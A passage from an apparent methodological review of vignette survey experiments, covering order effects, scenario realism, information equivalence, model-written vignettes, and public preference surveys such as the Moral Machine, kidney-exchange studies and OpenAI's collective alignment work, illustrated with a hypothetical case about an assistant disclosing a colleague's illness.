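Auspurg and Jäckle also review earlier experiments that varied the length of the task. Respondents generally coped well with eight attributes but answered less consistently with twelve, especially if they had less education. They became faster and more consistent over the first ten vignettes, but after the tenth they showed signs of fatigue or boredom, again mostly if they had less education. These findings fit Gutfleisch's advice to show each person no more than ten vignettes.

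In these experiments, tired respondents seemed to concentrate on a few prominent attributes and ignore the rest, rather than answer at random. In the disclosure example, they might keep noticing whether Daniel has agreed but stop noticing who is asking. The survey would then overstate the importance of consent relative to who is asking, and a larger sample would not correct the mistake.

The answer format also affects data quality. Sauer, Auspurg and Hinz (2020), in *Designing Multi-Factorial Survey Experiments*, analysed 7,895 ratings and found more problems, such as missing answers, when respondents had to supply their own number than when they used a rating scale. Vignettes presented as text and as tables produced similar results, but tables let researchers reorder the attributes without rewriting sentences.

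### What randomising the order can and cannot fix

The standard remedy for order effects is to randomise the order of the vignettes or to counterbalance it by giving each order to the same number of people. With either method, one case can still influence the next.

Suppose people who saw only one case would give the assistant a rating of 20 for telling a customer that Daniel is ill and 60 for telling his manager. Suppose also that judging the customer first lowers the manager's rating by 20 points, while judging the manager first has no effect on the customer's. If half the respondents see each order, the average ratings are:

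| Order | Telling the customer | Telling the manager | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer first | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Manager first | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Both groups together | 20 | 50 | 30 |

Randomising the order prevents one case from always having the advantage of coming first. But the combined rating of 50 for the manager matches neither group's rating, and the 30-point gap between the cases is smaller than the 40-point gap found when people judge them independently.

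Randomising the order works better when position affects every case equally. If people rated whichever case came second 10 points lower, the averages would be 15 and 55, and the difference would still be the correct 40 points. Carry-over that runs mainly in one direction, as in the tram experiments, does not cancel out.

Question order still affects individual answers. A respondent who rates telling the manager at 40 after judging the customer might have said 60 without the earlier question. Someone estimating the average opinion can at least report how much the order mattered. But a developer who uses each person's answers to build a profile of that person's values, or trains on every answer as a separate example, will treat the 40 as that person's opinion.

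Researchers can avoid carry-over between scenarios by analysing only the first vignette each person sees. In the disclosure survey, that would leave 300 of the 1,800 ratings, or about eight per vignette instead of 50. A reasonable compromise is to use all the ratings but check whether the first ones alone lead to the same conclusions. Some researchers start with extreme cases to show respondents the range they will judge, but Sauer and colleagues found that this gave results similar to a random order.

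### Is there a stable value to measure?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that moral intuitions are unreliable when order or wording can change them, so people need independent support before they are justified in trusting them. Demaree-Cotton replies that the reliability of intuitions depends on how often presentation changes people's answers. If 90 percent of people approve of an action under one presentation and 20 percent under another, presentation changes the answer for 70 in every 100. In the studies she collected, the average difference was only about 20 points, from which she infers that about 80 percent of people would have answered the same way either way.

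This 80 percent is better understood as an upper limit. If a new order moves 30 people in 100 from yes to no and 10 from no to yes, the totals change by only 20, but 40 people have changed their answers. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that researchers cannot measure the full extent of these effects by comparing different groups of people. They tested four kinds of effect by giving the same people both versions.

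Several influences could also add up. If each of three had an independent 20 percent chance of deciding an answer, only about 51 percent of answers (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) would be unaffected by all three. Demaree-Cotton discusses this possibility but notes that nobody had tested how such influences combine. The philosopher Joshua May has also argued that these influences change only a minority of moral judgments, and only slightly. In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) dispute May's estimates and argue that even effects of that size would be troubling.

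Demaree-Cotton expects smaller effects on everyday questions about which people have strong opinions. Auspurg and Jäckle's finding about uncertain attitudes supports this, although they measured certainty with a single question about whether it is hard to know what is just these days. However, philosophers who said they had stable opinions were no less affected than the rest, and effects also appeared in an everyday scenario about lying to a friend about a used car.

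The tram results are compatible with people having some stable values. In the 2015 experiment, only 2 percent of participants rated Switch worse than Push or Drop, and Switch had the least bad average rating in either order. The order changed how bad Switch seemed and whether people saw any difference between the cases. This effect is not just noise, since random errors would not keep making Switch look worse after Push. A developer could therefore be fairly confident that people find one action worse than another, but should be much less confident about the exact point at which they would want an assistant to refuse.

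Some of the change may be an improvement. Reading Push could make people notice that Switch also kills someone who would otherwise have lived, and a judgment that takes this into account is better informed than a first reaction. This explanation is less plausible for philosophers who have known both cases for years. Researchers could test it by letting participants revise all their answers after reading every case, which Wiegmann and colleagues deliberately prevented. If the two groups still disagreed after revising, the order would have influenced their considered judgments and not only their first impressions.

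## Experiments on realism and detail

Many of the experiments on order used scenarios about runaway boxcars, which few respondents will ever face. *Revisiting External Validity* (Bauman, McGraw and colleagues, 2014) argues that psychologists have come to rely too much on such cases, and distinguishes three kinds of realism. A scenario has experimental realism if it engages people and makes them take the study seriously, mundane realism if its events resemble ordinary life, and psychological realism if people think about it as they would about a real situation of that kind.

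A study can have one kind of realism without another. People don't normally have to choose which cage of mice gets a shock, but most of the students in the mouse experiment found the decision very uncomfortable. A vignette about a colleague's sick leave describes an everyday event, yet respondents may rate it without imagining how they would feel working beside that colleague.

### The case against far-fetched dilemmas

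Bauman and colleagues ran a small survey on each kind of realism. In the first, 84 students read either the switch version of the tram case or a version in which someone pushes a large stranger off a footbridge. Of those who read the footbridge version, 63 percent found it at least a little funny, compared with 33 percent for the switch, even though students considered the push more wrong. People tend to laugh at a violation when it seems harmless, so their amusement suggests that many students were not taking the deaths seriously.

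In the second survey, 223 people rated how realistic five scenarios were, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Scenario | Average realism |
|---|---|
| Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a tram | 3.5 |
| Switching a tram to another track | 3.9 |
| Heinz stealing a drug for his wife | 4.8 |
| Whether a gay couple should be able to marry | 6.4 |
| Whether a pregnant 19-year-old should be able to have an abortion | 6.5 |

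The last two are familiar political questions and do not ask anyone to choose a victim, so they make the tram cases look worse than a fair comparison would. The Heinz dilemma is a better comparison because it is also invented, and people still rated it about a point higher than the tram cases.

The third survey concerned psychological realism. Earlier research had found that people with strong moral convictions feel uncomfortable having friends or colleagues who disagree with them. Among 48 people who read the tram cases, this was true only of those who found the cases relatively realistic. Bauman and colleagues conclude that people become tolerant of moral disagreement when a situation seems unreal. The evidence is thin, because the sample was small and the result for the switch case was barely significant (p = 0.049). The researchers also measured how realistic each person found the cases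 instead of varying it, and people who care more about a dilemma may find it easier to picture.

Bauman and colleagues suggest keeping the trade-off in dilemmas but changing the setting, for example to a manager deciding whom to lay off or a hospital allocating a scarce treatment.

### Artificial cases as laboratories

Defenders of tram cases can reply that the artificiality is deliberate. A physicist may drop a feather in a vacuum because air resistance would otherwise hide how gravity acts on it. The tram case likewise removes legal penalties, personal relationships and uncertainty, leaving only the number of deaths and how they happen. In 1983 the psychologist Douglas Mook argued more generally that an experiment can test a theory under artificial conditions, and that researchers then apply the theory, rather than the laboratory result, to the outside world.

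Bauman and colleagues accept this argument but point out that even Mook thought psychological realism was necessary. Geneticists can learn about people from fruit flies because DNA works in much the same way in both, but someone studying bones could not, because flies have no bones.

The comparison with physics is also weak because moral considerations may not combine as simply as forces do. Gravity pulls on the feather just as hard when there is air in the tube, so the physicist can work out the effect of gravity first and add air resistance later. In the invented results for the disclosure example, however, risk mattered far less once Daniel had agreed. A researcher who studied risk in a story without any question of consent would miss this.

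Artificial cases suit Foot's purpose of testing a principle better than they suit the psychologists' purpose of estimating how much weight people give a consideration in ordinary life. Such estimates require cases that resemble ordinary life in the ways that affect that weight.

Answers to trolley cases probably don't reveal a general moral outlook either. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (2015) found very little relation between willingness to sacrifice one person for several and a genuinely utilitarian approach to ethics. Researchers also can no longer count on unrehearsed answers. Bauman and colleagues asked 70 psychology students about the switch case, and 64 percent recognised it.

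### Making scenarios more or less believable

People who doubt a story may answer a different question from the one the researcher asked. *When skeptical, stick with the norm* (2019) found that people gave more deontological answers to moral dilemmas, refusing to do the harm, when the dilemmas were less plausible.

The article considers two explanations. People may resist a story that seems to force an absurd choice on them, or they may weigh harms and benefits using their own estimates of what would happen. Suppose a reader is sure that the man on the footbridge will die if pushed, but thinks there is only a 15 percent chance that his body will stop the tram. Pushing him would then save 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 lives on average and kill one person. A reader who cared only about saving the most lives would refuse to push, and a researcher would wrongly record the refusal as deontological. The same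 reader would favour pushing if the chance were above 20 percent.

Other evidence supports the second explanation. In two experiments, adding information that influenced how likely a dilemma's outcomes seemed significantly changed how permissible people found the actions. Bauman and colleagues also describe a 2009 article by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who let participants say that they could not take the scenario seriously. About 5 percent did so in one study and 12 percent in another. Even after these people were excluded, doubts about whether the action would work significantly affected the other participants' choices. Besides excluding open sceptics, researchers should therefore ask everyone how likely they think each outcome is, or write a story that leaves less room for doubt.

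Virtual reality makes a scene more vivid without making its consequences real. Indrajeet Patil and colleagues in 2014, and Kathryn Francis and colleagues in 2016, compared written dilemmas with simulated ones. In both studies, people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several in the simulation. The difference went in the same direction as in the mouse experiment, but it is hard to attribute to realism alone. Francis and colleagues, for example, compared a judgment about a text with an action in a simulated scene, so the task changed along with the medium.

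A more modest way to add realism is to connect the vignette to a decision that respondents already face. The Luxembourg survey used earlier to illustrate regression was partly a test of this idea. Some recruiters rated fictitious applicants for a vacancy they were actually trying to fill, and others rated the same applicants for a typical job in the same field. The researchers expected real vacancies to measure the disadvantages for foreign and unemployed applicants more accurately. But none of the main effects of migrant background, sex or unemployment differed significantly between the two versions, in either catering or IT.

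This is weak evidence that the realism of the vacancy is unimportant. Only 93 recruiters took part, and the researchers compared two separate samples because there were too few vacancies to assign recruiters to the versions at random. One of 16 comparisons within narrower categories showed a difference at the 10 percent significance level, but one or two would be expected by chance. Real vacancies did seem to attract more respondents, with a response rate of 22 percent compared with 13 percent.

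### What readers fill in

Even a realistic vignette leaves out most of the situation, and readers fill in the rest. This is a problem when changing one attribute also changes what they fill in. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two versions of a vignette information equivalent if they lead readers to the same beliefs about everything except the attribute under study. Random assignment cannot guarantee this, because the text itself causes the beliefs to differ.

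Their main example concerns whether people are less willing to attack a democracy. They asked 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and randomly described it as a democracy or not. They also asked what the country had been like ten years earlier, including its region, wealth, religion and relations with the United States. A country's present form of government cannot change its past, so the answers should have been the same in both groups. A check like this, which looks for an effect where there should be none, is called a placebo test.

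The basic vignette failed all ten tests. People who read that the country was a democracy were more likely to think it had been rich, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States. These assumptions, rather than democracy itself, could therefore explain any reluctance to attack it.

Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Telling respondents that the situation was general and not about a specific country made little difference.
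- Stating the country's military strength, trade and alliances reduced the differences in beliefs about those features and closely related ones, but seldom removed them. Beliefs about wealth, religion and race still differed greatly.
- Building an accident into the story worked best. In this version, an officer shot the president of a fragile democracy. The president either died, after which the army seized power, or survived, and democracy survived too. Since the outcome depended on where the bullet hit, it gave readers little reason to infer anything else about the country.

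In every version, people were less willing to use force against a democracy. The effect was slightly larger in the version with the accident. Failing a placebo test therefore does not prove that a result is wrong, though it leaves the result open to another explanation.

Using an accident in the story also limits what the researcher can conclude. The story about the president concerns fragile democracies, and readers may sympathise with a leader who has survived a shooting. To check this, Dafoe and colleagues wrote a version in which the target was a dictator whose death led to democracy, and obtained a similar estimate. Describing a random process does not always keep respondents' other beliefs the same, either. In another experiment, respondents read about employees who won or lost a childcare place in their firm's lottery, and the two groups still formed somewhat different beliefs about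 the firm. Perhaps those who read about losing assumed that the firm offered very few places.

The disclosure example probably has this problem. Readers may suspect something serious or embarrassing if Daniel has asked the assistant not to tell anyone that he is ill, but assume he has a cold if he has agreed to let it tell people. Suppose 70 percent of readers think the illness is serious when he refuses and 30 percent when he agrees, and that this belief lowers their rating by 20 points. The difference in belief would then account for 20 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 8 of the 45 points that the earlier example attributed to consent.

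The researcher could check this by asking respondents, after they rate the vignette, how serious they think the illness is. Stating that Daniel has flu would remove most of the guesswork. A chance event could also determine the risk attribute. For example, repairs were due to close the office last week, and they either went ahead, so Daniel worked from home, or were postponed, so he sat with six colleagues. A chance event that determines his consent is harder to invent, because consent is a decision and readers will look for his reasons.

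Whether these assumptions are a problem depends on what the developer wants to know. If people who refuse consent are usually more seriously ill, readers who assume this may give good advice about typical refusals. But a developer who wants to know how much weight an assistant should give to consent itself has to separate consent from severity of illness.

### The price of detail

Adding facts to a vignette leaves readers less to guess but gives them more to read. It can also make the story less believable, since some combinations of facts rarely occur. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues repeated three political science experiments, each with more than 4,000 people, and varied how abstract the vignettes were.

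Two of the experiments varied the amount of detail. One was about trade deals that created or destroyed jobs in the United States and another country. The other was about using nuclear weapons when a conventional attack was more or less likely to succeed. In both, extra background weakened the effect of the attribute under study without reversing it. People who read the longer vignettes were also worse at remembering which version of the attribute they had seen.

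In the trade experiment, some respondents read background that was filler, while others read background likely to influence their reaction to the deal. Only the second kind significantly weakened the effect. Brutger and colleagues explain this by poorer recall, which is probably partly right. But relevant background also gives people other things to weigh, so the attribute might lose influence even among those who remember it perfectly.

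Weaker effects require larger samples. Suppose an attribute changes answers by 10 points among people who notice it and not at all among the rest. If 90 percent notice it in a short vignette and 70 percent in a long one, the average effect falls from 9 points to 7. The researcher needs about 65 percent more respondents to estimate the effect with the same relative precision, because (9/7)² is about 1.65.

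The larger effect in the short vignette is not necessarily more accurate, because an attribute is hard to miss in a two-sentence story but competes with everything else in life. *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) compared survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same topics. The information in the surveys increased people's knowledge and changed their attitudes, while the two real announcements had a discernible effect only on people whom the news reached. Brutger and colleagues therefore recommend short vignettes for finding out whether an attribute has any effect, and suggest that richer ones may be better for judging its importance relative to other considerations.

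Detail can also supply facts that people need, as the longer descriptions may have done in the Cambridge shock study, so length alone is a poor guide. In the disclosure example, it makes sense to name Daniel's illness, since a person deciding whether to tell would often know what it is and care, but giving the colour of the office carpet would only make the text longer.

Other kinds of abstraction mattered less. Explicitly calling a scenario hypothetical made no detectable difference in the experiments by Brutger and colleagues. This is compatible with the laboratory experiments on real shocks and money, because respondents' answers had no consequences whether or not the scenario was called hypothetical. In the nuclear experiment, the effect of the attack's chances of success was also similar whether the target was Syria, an unnamed country, an invented country called Malaguay, or Bolivia,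 a real country that respondents had less reason to associate with the events described. An odd setting may therefore leave an attribute's effect largely intact, even if it can change the overall rate, as the plausibility research suggests. The exception was political endorsements, where well-known politicians such as Donald Trump and Joe Biden had more influence than invented ones.

### Ratings of model-written vignettes and images

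Arnold and colleagues asked 66 people to rate vignettes about someone with social anxiety, depression or schizophrenia. Some participants read vignettes written by people, and others read vignettes that ChatGPT-4o had written and clinical experts had reviewed. Ratings of realism, clarity, engagement and emotional impact did not differ significantly between the two kinds. Participants also considered them about equally likely to have been written by an AI, and about equally likely to describe the intended diagnosis.

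With 66 participants, the study could have missed differences that matter. The estimated effect of model authorship on whether people suspected an AI was 0.09, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.40, so the true effect could be more than four times as large or in the opposite direction. The expert review also makes the result hard to apply to developers who generate thousands of scenarios and read only a few.

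Models can now also generate images for vignettes. *Using AI for Generating Visual Vignettes* (2025), a conference presentation, proposes varying the attributes in generated images as systematically as in text. It predicts that images will be more realistic and engaging, but warns that people may interpret them differently or rely too heavily on visual cues. A journal article on the same approach, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Generate Visual Vignettes in Factorial Survey Experiments* (2025), acknowledges that text is flexible and easy to use.

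Pictures make information equivalence harder to achieve. A sentence can mention a customer without giving her age, clothes or skin colour, but a photorealistic image has to show them. If the researcher asks an image model to replace the customer with a manager, the new image may also have an older face and a more expensive office. Editing one part of a fixed image would help, though respondents could still draw conclusions from the face. The researcher would need several faces for each role, and placebo questions about what respondents inferred from them.

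A high realism rating mainly shows that readers find the events believable, which is evidence of mundane realism. Realism ratings are worth collecting because a low rating is a sign that people may doubt the facts or not take the task seriously. But readers who find a story believable may still miss the attribute that the researcher varied, or make different assumptions in different versions. Ratings of single stories also cannot reveal a confound that runs through the whole set.

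High realism ratings don't guarantee that responses to vignettes will match behaviour. Forster and Neugebauer found no better match among employers who considered the profiles realistic, and the Swiss vignette that looked most like the real leaflet matched behaviour poorly. Two sets of vignettes can both score 6 out of 7 for realism and still lead to different conclusions about when an assistant should reveal that Daniel is ill. A more informative test of model-written vignettes would randomly assign people to model-written or human-written versions with the same attributes, then compare the attribute effects and overall rates.

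## Surveys that collect moral preferences for use in AI systems

Some researchers have collected people's judgments about scenarios so that machines could act on those judgments. Their surveys have covered self-driving cars, kidney transplants and, more recently, chatbots. Flaws in the questions can affect the machines' decisions. One easily overlooked flaw is leaving out the answer that people most want to give.

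### The Moral Machine

The largest of these surveys is the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that visitors from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions on the site. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* puts the number of participants at about 2.3 million.

Every scenario shows a self-driving car that must either stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes a girl, an old man, an executive, a homeless person and a dog.

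Each session had 13 scenarios, one of them entirely random. The other 12 tested six contrasts, with two scenarios for each: women or men, young or old, fit or unfit, high or low social status, people or pets, and more or fewer characters. In all 12, the program also randomised which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. These nine attributes allowed about 26 million scenarios, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

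Participants most strongly preferred to spare people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger characters than older ones. Since one group always had to die, this means they spared the young in roughly 75 percent of these choices. They also favoured pedestrians who crossed legally and people of higher status, and to a lesser extent women and the physically fit. The preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries, and stronger in a cluster of Latin American countries and countries with French influence.

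Awad and colleagues proposed the three strongest preferences as building blocks for machine ethics, or at least as topics that policymakers should consider. They compared these preferences with rules that a German ethics commission published in 2017. The German rules also put people before animals, but they prohibit any distinction by age. Awad and colleagues warned that policymakers who give children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children, but they did not say that Germany should change its rule.

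The standard error of the age effect is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but that precision applies only to people who chose to visit the website. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not represent any country's population and that policymakers should not treat the results as definitive.

### When equal treatment is not an option

The Moral Machine's crash scenarios did not let visitors answer that the car should ignore age or sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether offering that option changed people's answers. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how carmakers should program self-driving cars, asking about one attribute at a time. Some participants had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. Others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

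When people had two options, the results closely matched the Moral Machine's, and 87.7 percent chose to save women over men. When they could also choose equal treatment, 97.9 percent chose it for men and women, and about 80 percent chose it for children and the elderly. Equal treatment was the most popular answer on every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

In their reply (2020), Awad and colleagues point out that the word "kill" appears in the first two options but not in the third. The third option could just as accurately have said that the car should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people, and fewer people would have chosen it. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this in a second survey, of 843 Americans, where the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the attribute. For gender, 92.6 percent still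 chose it. But on half the questions, support for equal treatment fell by 16 percentage points or more, and 53.1 percent now wanted the car to favour people who obeyed the law. The wording therefore explains some of the support for equal treatment, but little of it for gender.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had set a slider for each attribute after their 13 decisions, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Most of the slider results agreed with the choices made in the crash scenarios, including a clear preference for the young. The exception was social status, where users had favoured high-status characters in the scenarios but set the slider to equal treatment.

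The sliders are weak evidence against Bigman and Gray on age. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's forced choices, which may have influenced where the user left it. Users had also just chosen who should die in 13 scenarios, and earlier questions can affect later answers. Whether most people want a car to consider age is still unsettled.

Awad and colleagues further argue that anyone who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it in the scenarios, for instance by always sparing pedestrians who crossed legally, and that if millions had done so, there would have been no age effect. People who ignored age completely would indeed produce no age effect, but others may have used age to break a tie. Suppose that 20 percent of people always want the car to spare the young. The other 80 percent want equal treatment, but when forced to choose they spare the young 68 percent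 of the time. The young are then spared in 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.68 = 74 percent of choices between young and old, which is an age effect of 49 points. A forced choice can therefore make a tie-breaker that most people would never want in a car's software look like a principle.

An added option can also mislead, because people may choose it to avoid a hard question. A researcher can first ask whether an attribute should count at all, then ask for a forced choice in a separate question. The options should also include whatever the machine could really do. If the disclosure survey offered only "tell" and "refuse", it would miss everyone who thinks the assistant should suggest contacting Daniel directly.

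### Choosing between kidney patients

Deciding who gets a kidney is a less artificial problem, because hospitals have to do it. In a kidney exchange, patients who are medically incompatible with their willing donors swap donors. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets often tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used public judgments to break the ties.

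They began by asking 100 people which attributes of patients should and should not count. The most popular were age, health-related behaviour and general health, though the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Another 289 people then judged all 28 possible pairs of eight fictional patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and were either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission.

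To turn these choices into scores, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. If patients i and j have scores p_i and p_j, the model predicts that people will choose i with probability:

p_i / (p_i + p_j)

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank had a score of 1, and the same patient with skin cancer had 0.24. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the healthy one 1 / 1.24 = 81 percent of the time. The scores describe how often people choose a patient, not how much better they think the choice is. So, as Freedman and colleagues point out, a score about four times as high does not mean that saving the healthy patient is four times as important.

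The survey had not asked people to weigh different numbers of patients against each other, so the algorithm used the scores only to choose between sets of swaps with the same number of transplants. In simulations without the scores, about 62 percent of patients of every type found a match. Even this limited use of the scores led the highest-scoring type to find a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type, a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer. Freedman and colleagues offered this as a proof of concept and advised against using their scores for real patients.

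### The same person on another day

The predicted 81 percent could mean that 81 percent of people always prefer the healthy patient, or that everyone prefers that patient on about four days out of five. A survey that asks each question once cannot distinguish the two. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) therefore asked the same people to make the same choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

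Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies and analysed the answers of 19 people in one and 52 in the other. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and six of these pairs appeared repeatedly with the patients and attributes in a different order. In the larger study, people departed from their usual choice at most 1 percent of the time on the three easy repeated pairs and 12 to 14 percent of the time on the three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer.

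These figures understate how often two answers conflict, because they count departures from each person's most common choice. Given how much people varied, two answers by the same person to the same controversial pair would differ roughly 20 percent of the time.

People do not seem to have changed their answers mainly through carelessness. On the controversial pairs, they took a median of 8 seconds over answers that differed from their usual choice and 6 seconds over the others. They also changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that they saw the two patients as nearly equal. Some may have been indifferent, in which case choosing differently on different days is not a mistake.

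In one controversial pair, Patient A would gain 10 years of life and had an elderly dependent, while Patient B would gain 20 years and had no dependents. They also differed in waiting time, weight and ability to work. Of all answers, 53 percent favoured A. A single round of answers would not have shown whether this near-even split came from individual indecision or from disagreement between people. If everyone had been undecided and chosen at random, people would have given their most common answer only about 59 percent of the time over 20 presentations. They actually did so 86 percent of the time, so most had a fairly settled view and the split was mainly a disagreement between people.

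### How a fitted model turns a change of mind into noise

A preference model usually gives each attribute a weight and predicts choices from the differences between the two patients:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = the sum of each weight × (A's value − B's value)

Suppose a woman chooses A in eight sessions out of ten. The model fits these answers best when the right-hand side equals ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39, which gives A an 80 percent chance next time. This estimate is the same whether her two choices of B were slips on random days or came in the last two sessions, after she had thought of a new reason to prefer B. If she has changed her mind, the model will still predict A.

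Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*. They analysed the choices of 404 people who completed three to five sessions, each with 60 pairs of patients described by eight attributes. Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 percent of the time on average. The rates for the public could well be higher, because 1,227 people had passed the attention checks and those who came back for at least three sessions were probably more conscientious.

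Models fitted to different sessions of the same person also agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. The correlation was only −0.12, so steady change over time explained little of the inconsistency. Boerstler and colleagues had found that two models of the same person, each fitted to one session, agreed on about 80 percent of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73 percent. These figures are close, but they aren't directly comparable, because the models of different people used the answers from all their sessions and were therefore more accurate. Much of the apparent change within a person comes from fitting a model to only 60 answers, since single-session models agreed just 89 percent of the time even when Boerstler and colleagues simulated people who followed fixed rules perfectly.

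In the 2025 study, the models' error rates were up to 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and models were least stable than for people whose answers and models were most stable. Some of this error is unavoidable. If someone picks one option 80 percent of the time and varies at random, no model can predict that choice correctly more than 80 percent of the time. A high error rate therefore does not by itself show that a model misrepresents the person's values.

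The more stable participants relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired or worked out what they cared about. A developer should follow the change only if it came from reflection, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers cannot identify the cause from choices alone. One remedy is to show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by.

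### Reasons that pairwise choices miss

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about how they would choose between kidney patients. Two of the three pairs of patients they discussed came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, whose participants had often reversed their choices on those pairs.

Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum does not capture. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. A model with a single weight per child will wrongly predict that they prefer a parent of two to a parent of one. Others counted waiting time only once it approached the five to ten years that patients typically survive on dialysis. Factors also interacted, as when two participants said that a patient's children matter only if the children are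 young, or if the patient is young enough for that to be likely.

Four of the 20 participants changed their minds while explaining themselves. One had said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, then began to treat it as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some wanted more information. If people fill such gaps with different assumptions on different days, they may reverse a choice even though their values have not changed.

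Twenty interviews cannot show how common these rules are, and people's explanations may not match what drives their choices. Some participants also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. But the interviews show that two people can make the same choice for reasons that would lead them to choose differently in another case, which is a good reason to ask at least some respondents to explain their answers.

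### The same act in different circumstances

*Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) varies the circumstances in which someone breaks a moral rule, whereas the kidney surveys vary the people affected and keep the decision the same. It covers six acts: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. Each act has 50 scenarios, prepared partly with a language model. In one, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night.

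Each of the 101 participants judged 50 of the 300 scenarios by answering "blame", "neutral" or "support". For the farmer, 59 percent of answers were "support", 24 percent "neutral" and 18 percent "blame". Morlat and colleagues used the full distribution of answers to group scenarios that had divided people in similar ways. A language model then listed circumstances that the scenarios in a group shared, such as a patient's explicit consent to euthanasia, and a statistical model used these circumstances to predict which group a scenario belonged to.

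This preserves disagreement that a single label would erase, but only about 17 people judged each scenario, so the farmer's 59 percent has a standard error of about 12 points. The final test discards the disagreement, because it counts a prediction as correct if it matches the most common answer. The method was right about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for language models that answered directly. Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so the language models were a weak baseline.

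The "neutral" option is ambiguous. Respondents might choose it because they consider the act morally unimportant, because they think the reasons for and against it balance, or because they cannot decide without knowing more. A developer would want an assistant to act differently in each case.

### Public input on chatbots

AI developers have begun to survey the public about their products. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant read between 5 and 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave.

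On average, participants agreed with the language model's ranking about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political, sexual or graphic content and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The same average could result from a minority disagreeing often or from everyone disagreeing occasionally. It also depends on one language model's interpretation of a document that can be read in many ways.

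OpenAI based proposed changes to the Model Spec on preferences that participants widely shared. It adopted some, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. It left disagreement among participants to future research, while acknowledging that no single default will satisfy everyone on some questions. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI said in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it was still investing in this kind of public feedback.

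Other exercises do not use scenarios. The AI developer Anthropic asked 51,993 Americans directly about their hopes and fears for AI, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026) in *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识*. Such answers can guide a company's priorities, but they are of little use in deciding what a chatbot should do in a particular conversation. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) proposes building evaluations from people's reports of their own experiences with AI, which could include situations that a company would not think of when it writes the requests itself.

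### What averages and majorities do to disagreement

A developer who wants one rule for everybody has to combine the answers somehow, and the usual methods can produce a rule that few people hold. Suppose that 55 percent of respondents think the assistant should reveal Daniel's illness whenever the risk to others is high, whatever he wants. The other 45 percent think it should do so whenever he has agreed, whatever the risk. Their answers would be:

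| Situation | Say the assistant should tell |
|---|---|
| Low risk, consent refused | 0% |
| Low risk, consent given | 45% |
| High risk, consent refused | 55% |
| High risk, consent given | 100% |

Nobody in the survey weighs risk against consent, but a regression on these answers gives risk an effect of 55 points and consent an effect of 45, as if people gave both nearly equal weight. If the developer follows the majority in each situation, the assistant will tell whenever the risk is high, and Daniel's wishes will never matter, although 45 percent of people think they should decide the question. Acting only on widely shared preferences, as OpenAI did, would settle the first and last situations and leave the other two open.

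Comparing group averages may not reveal the split either. Awad and colleagues found that none of six characteristics, such as sex, income and religiosity, divided Moral Machine users into groups with opposite preferences, but individuals within each group could still have disagreed sharply. To find out whether they did, a researcher has to give each person enough scenarios to identify the rule that person follows, and keep the individual answers. The developer could then test whether both camps would accept a different response in the two disputed situations, such as having the assistant ask Daniel before it says anything.

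## Scenario sets written by language models: how they are made, checked and used in training

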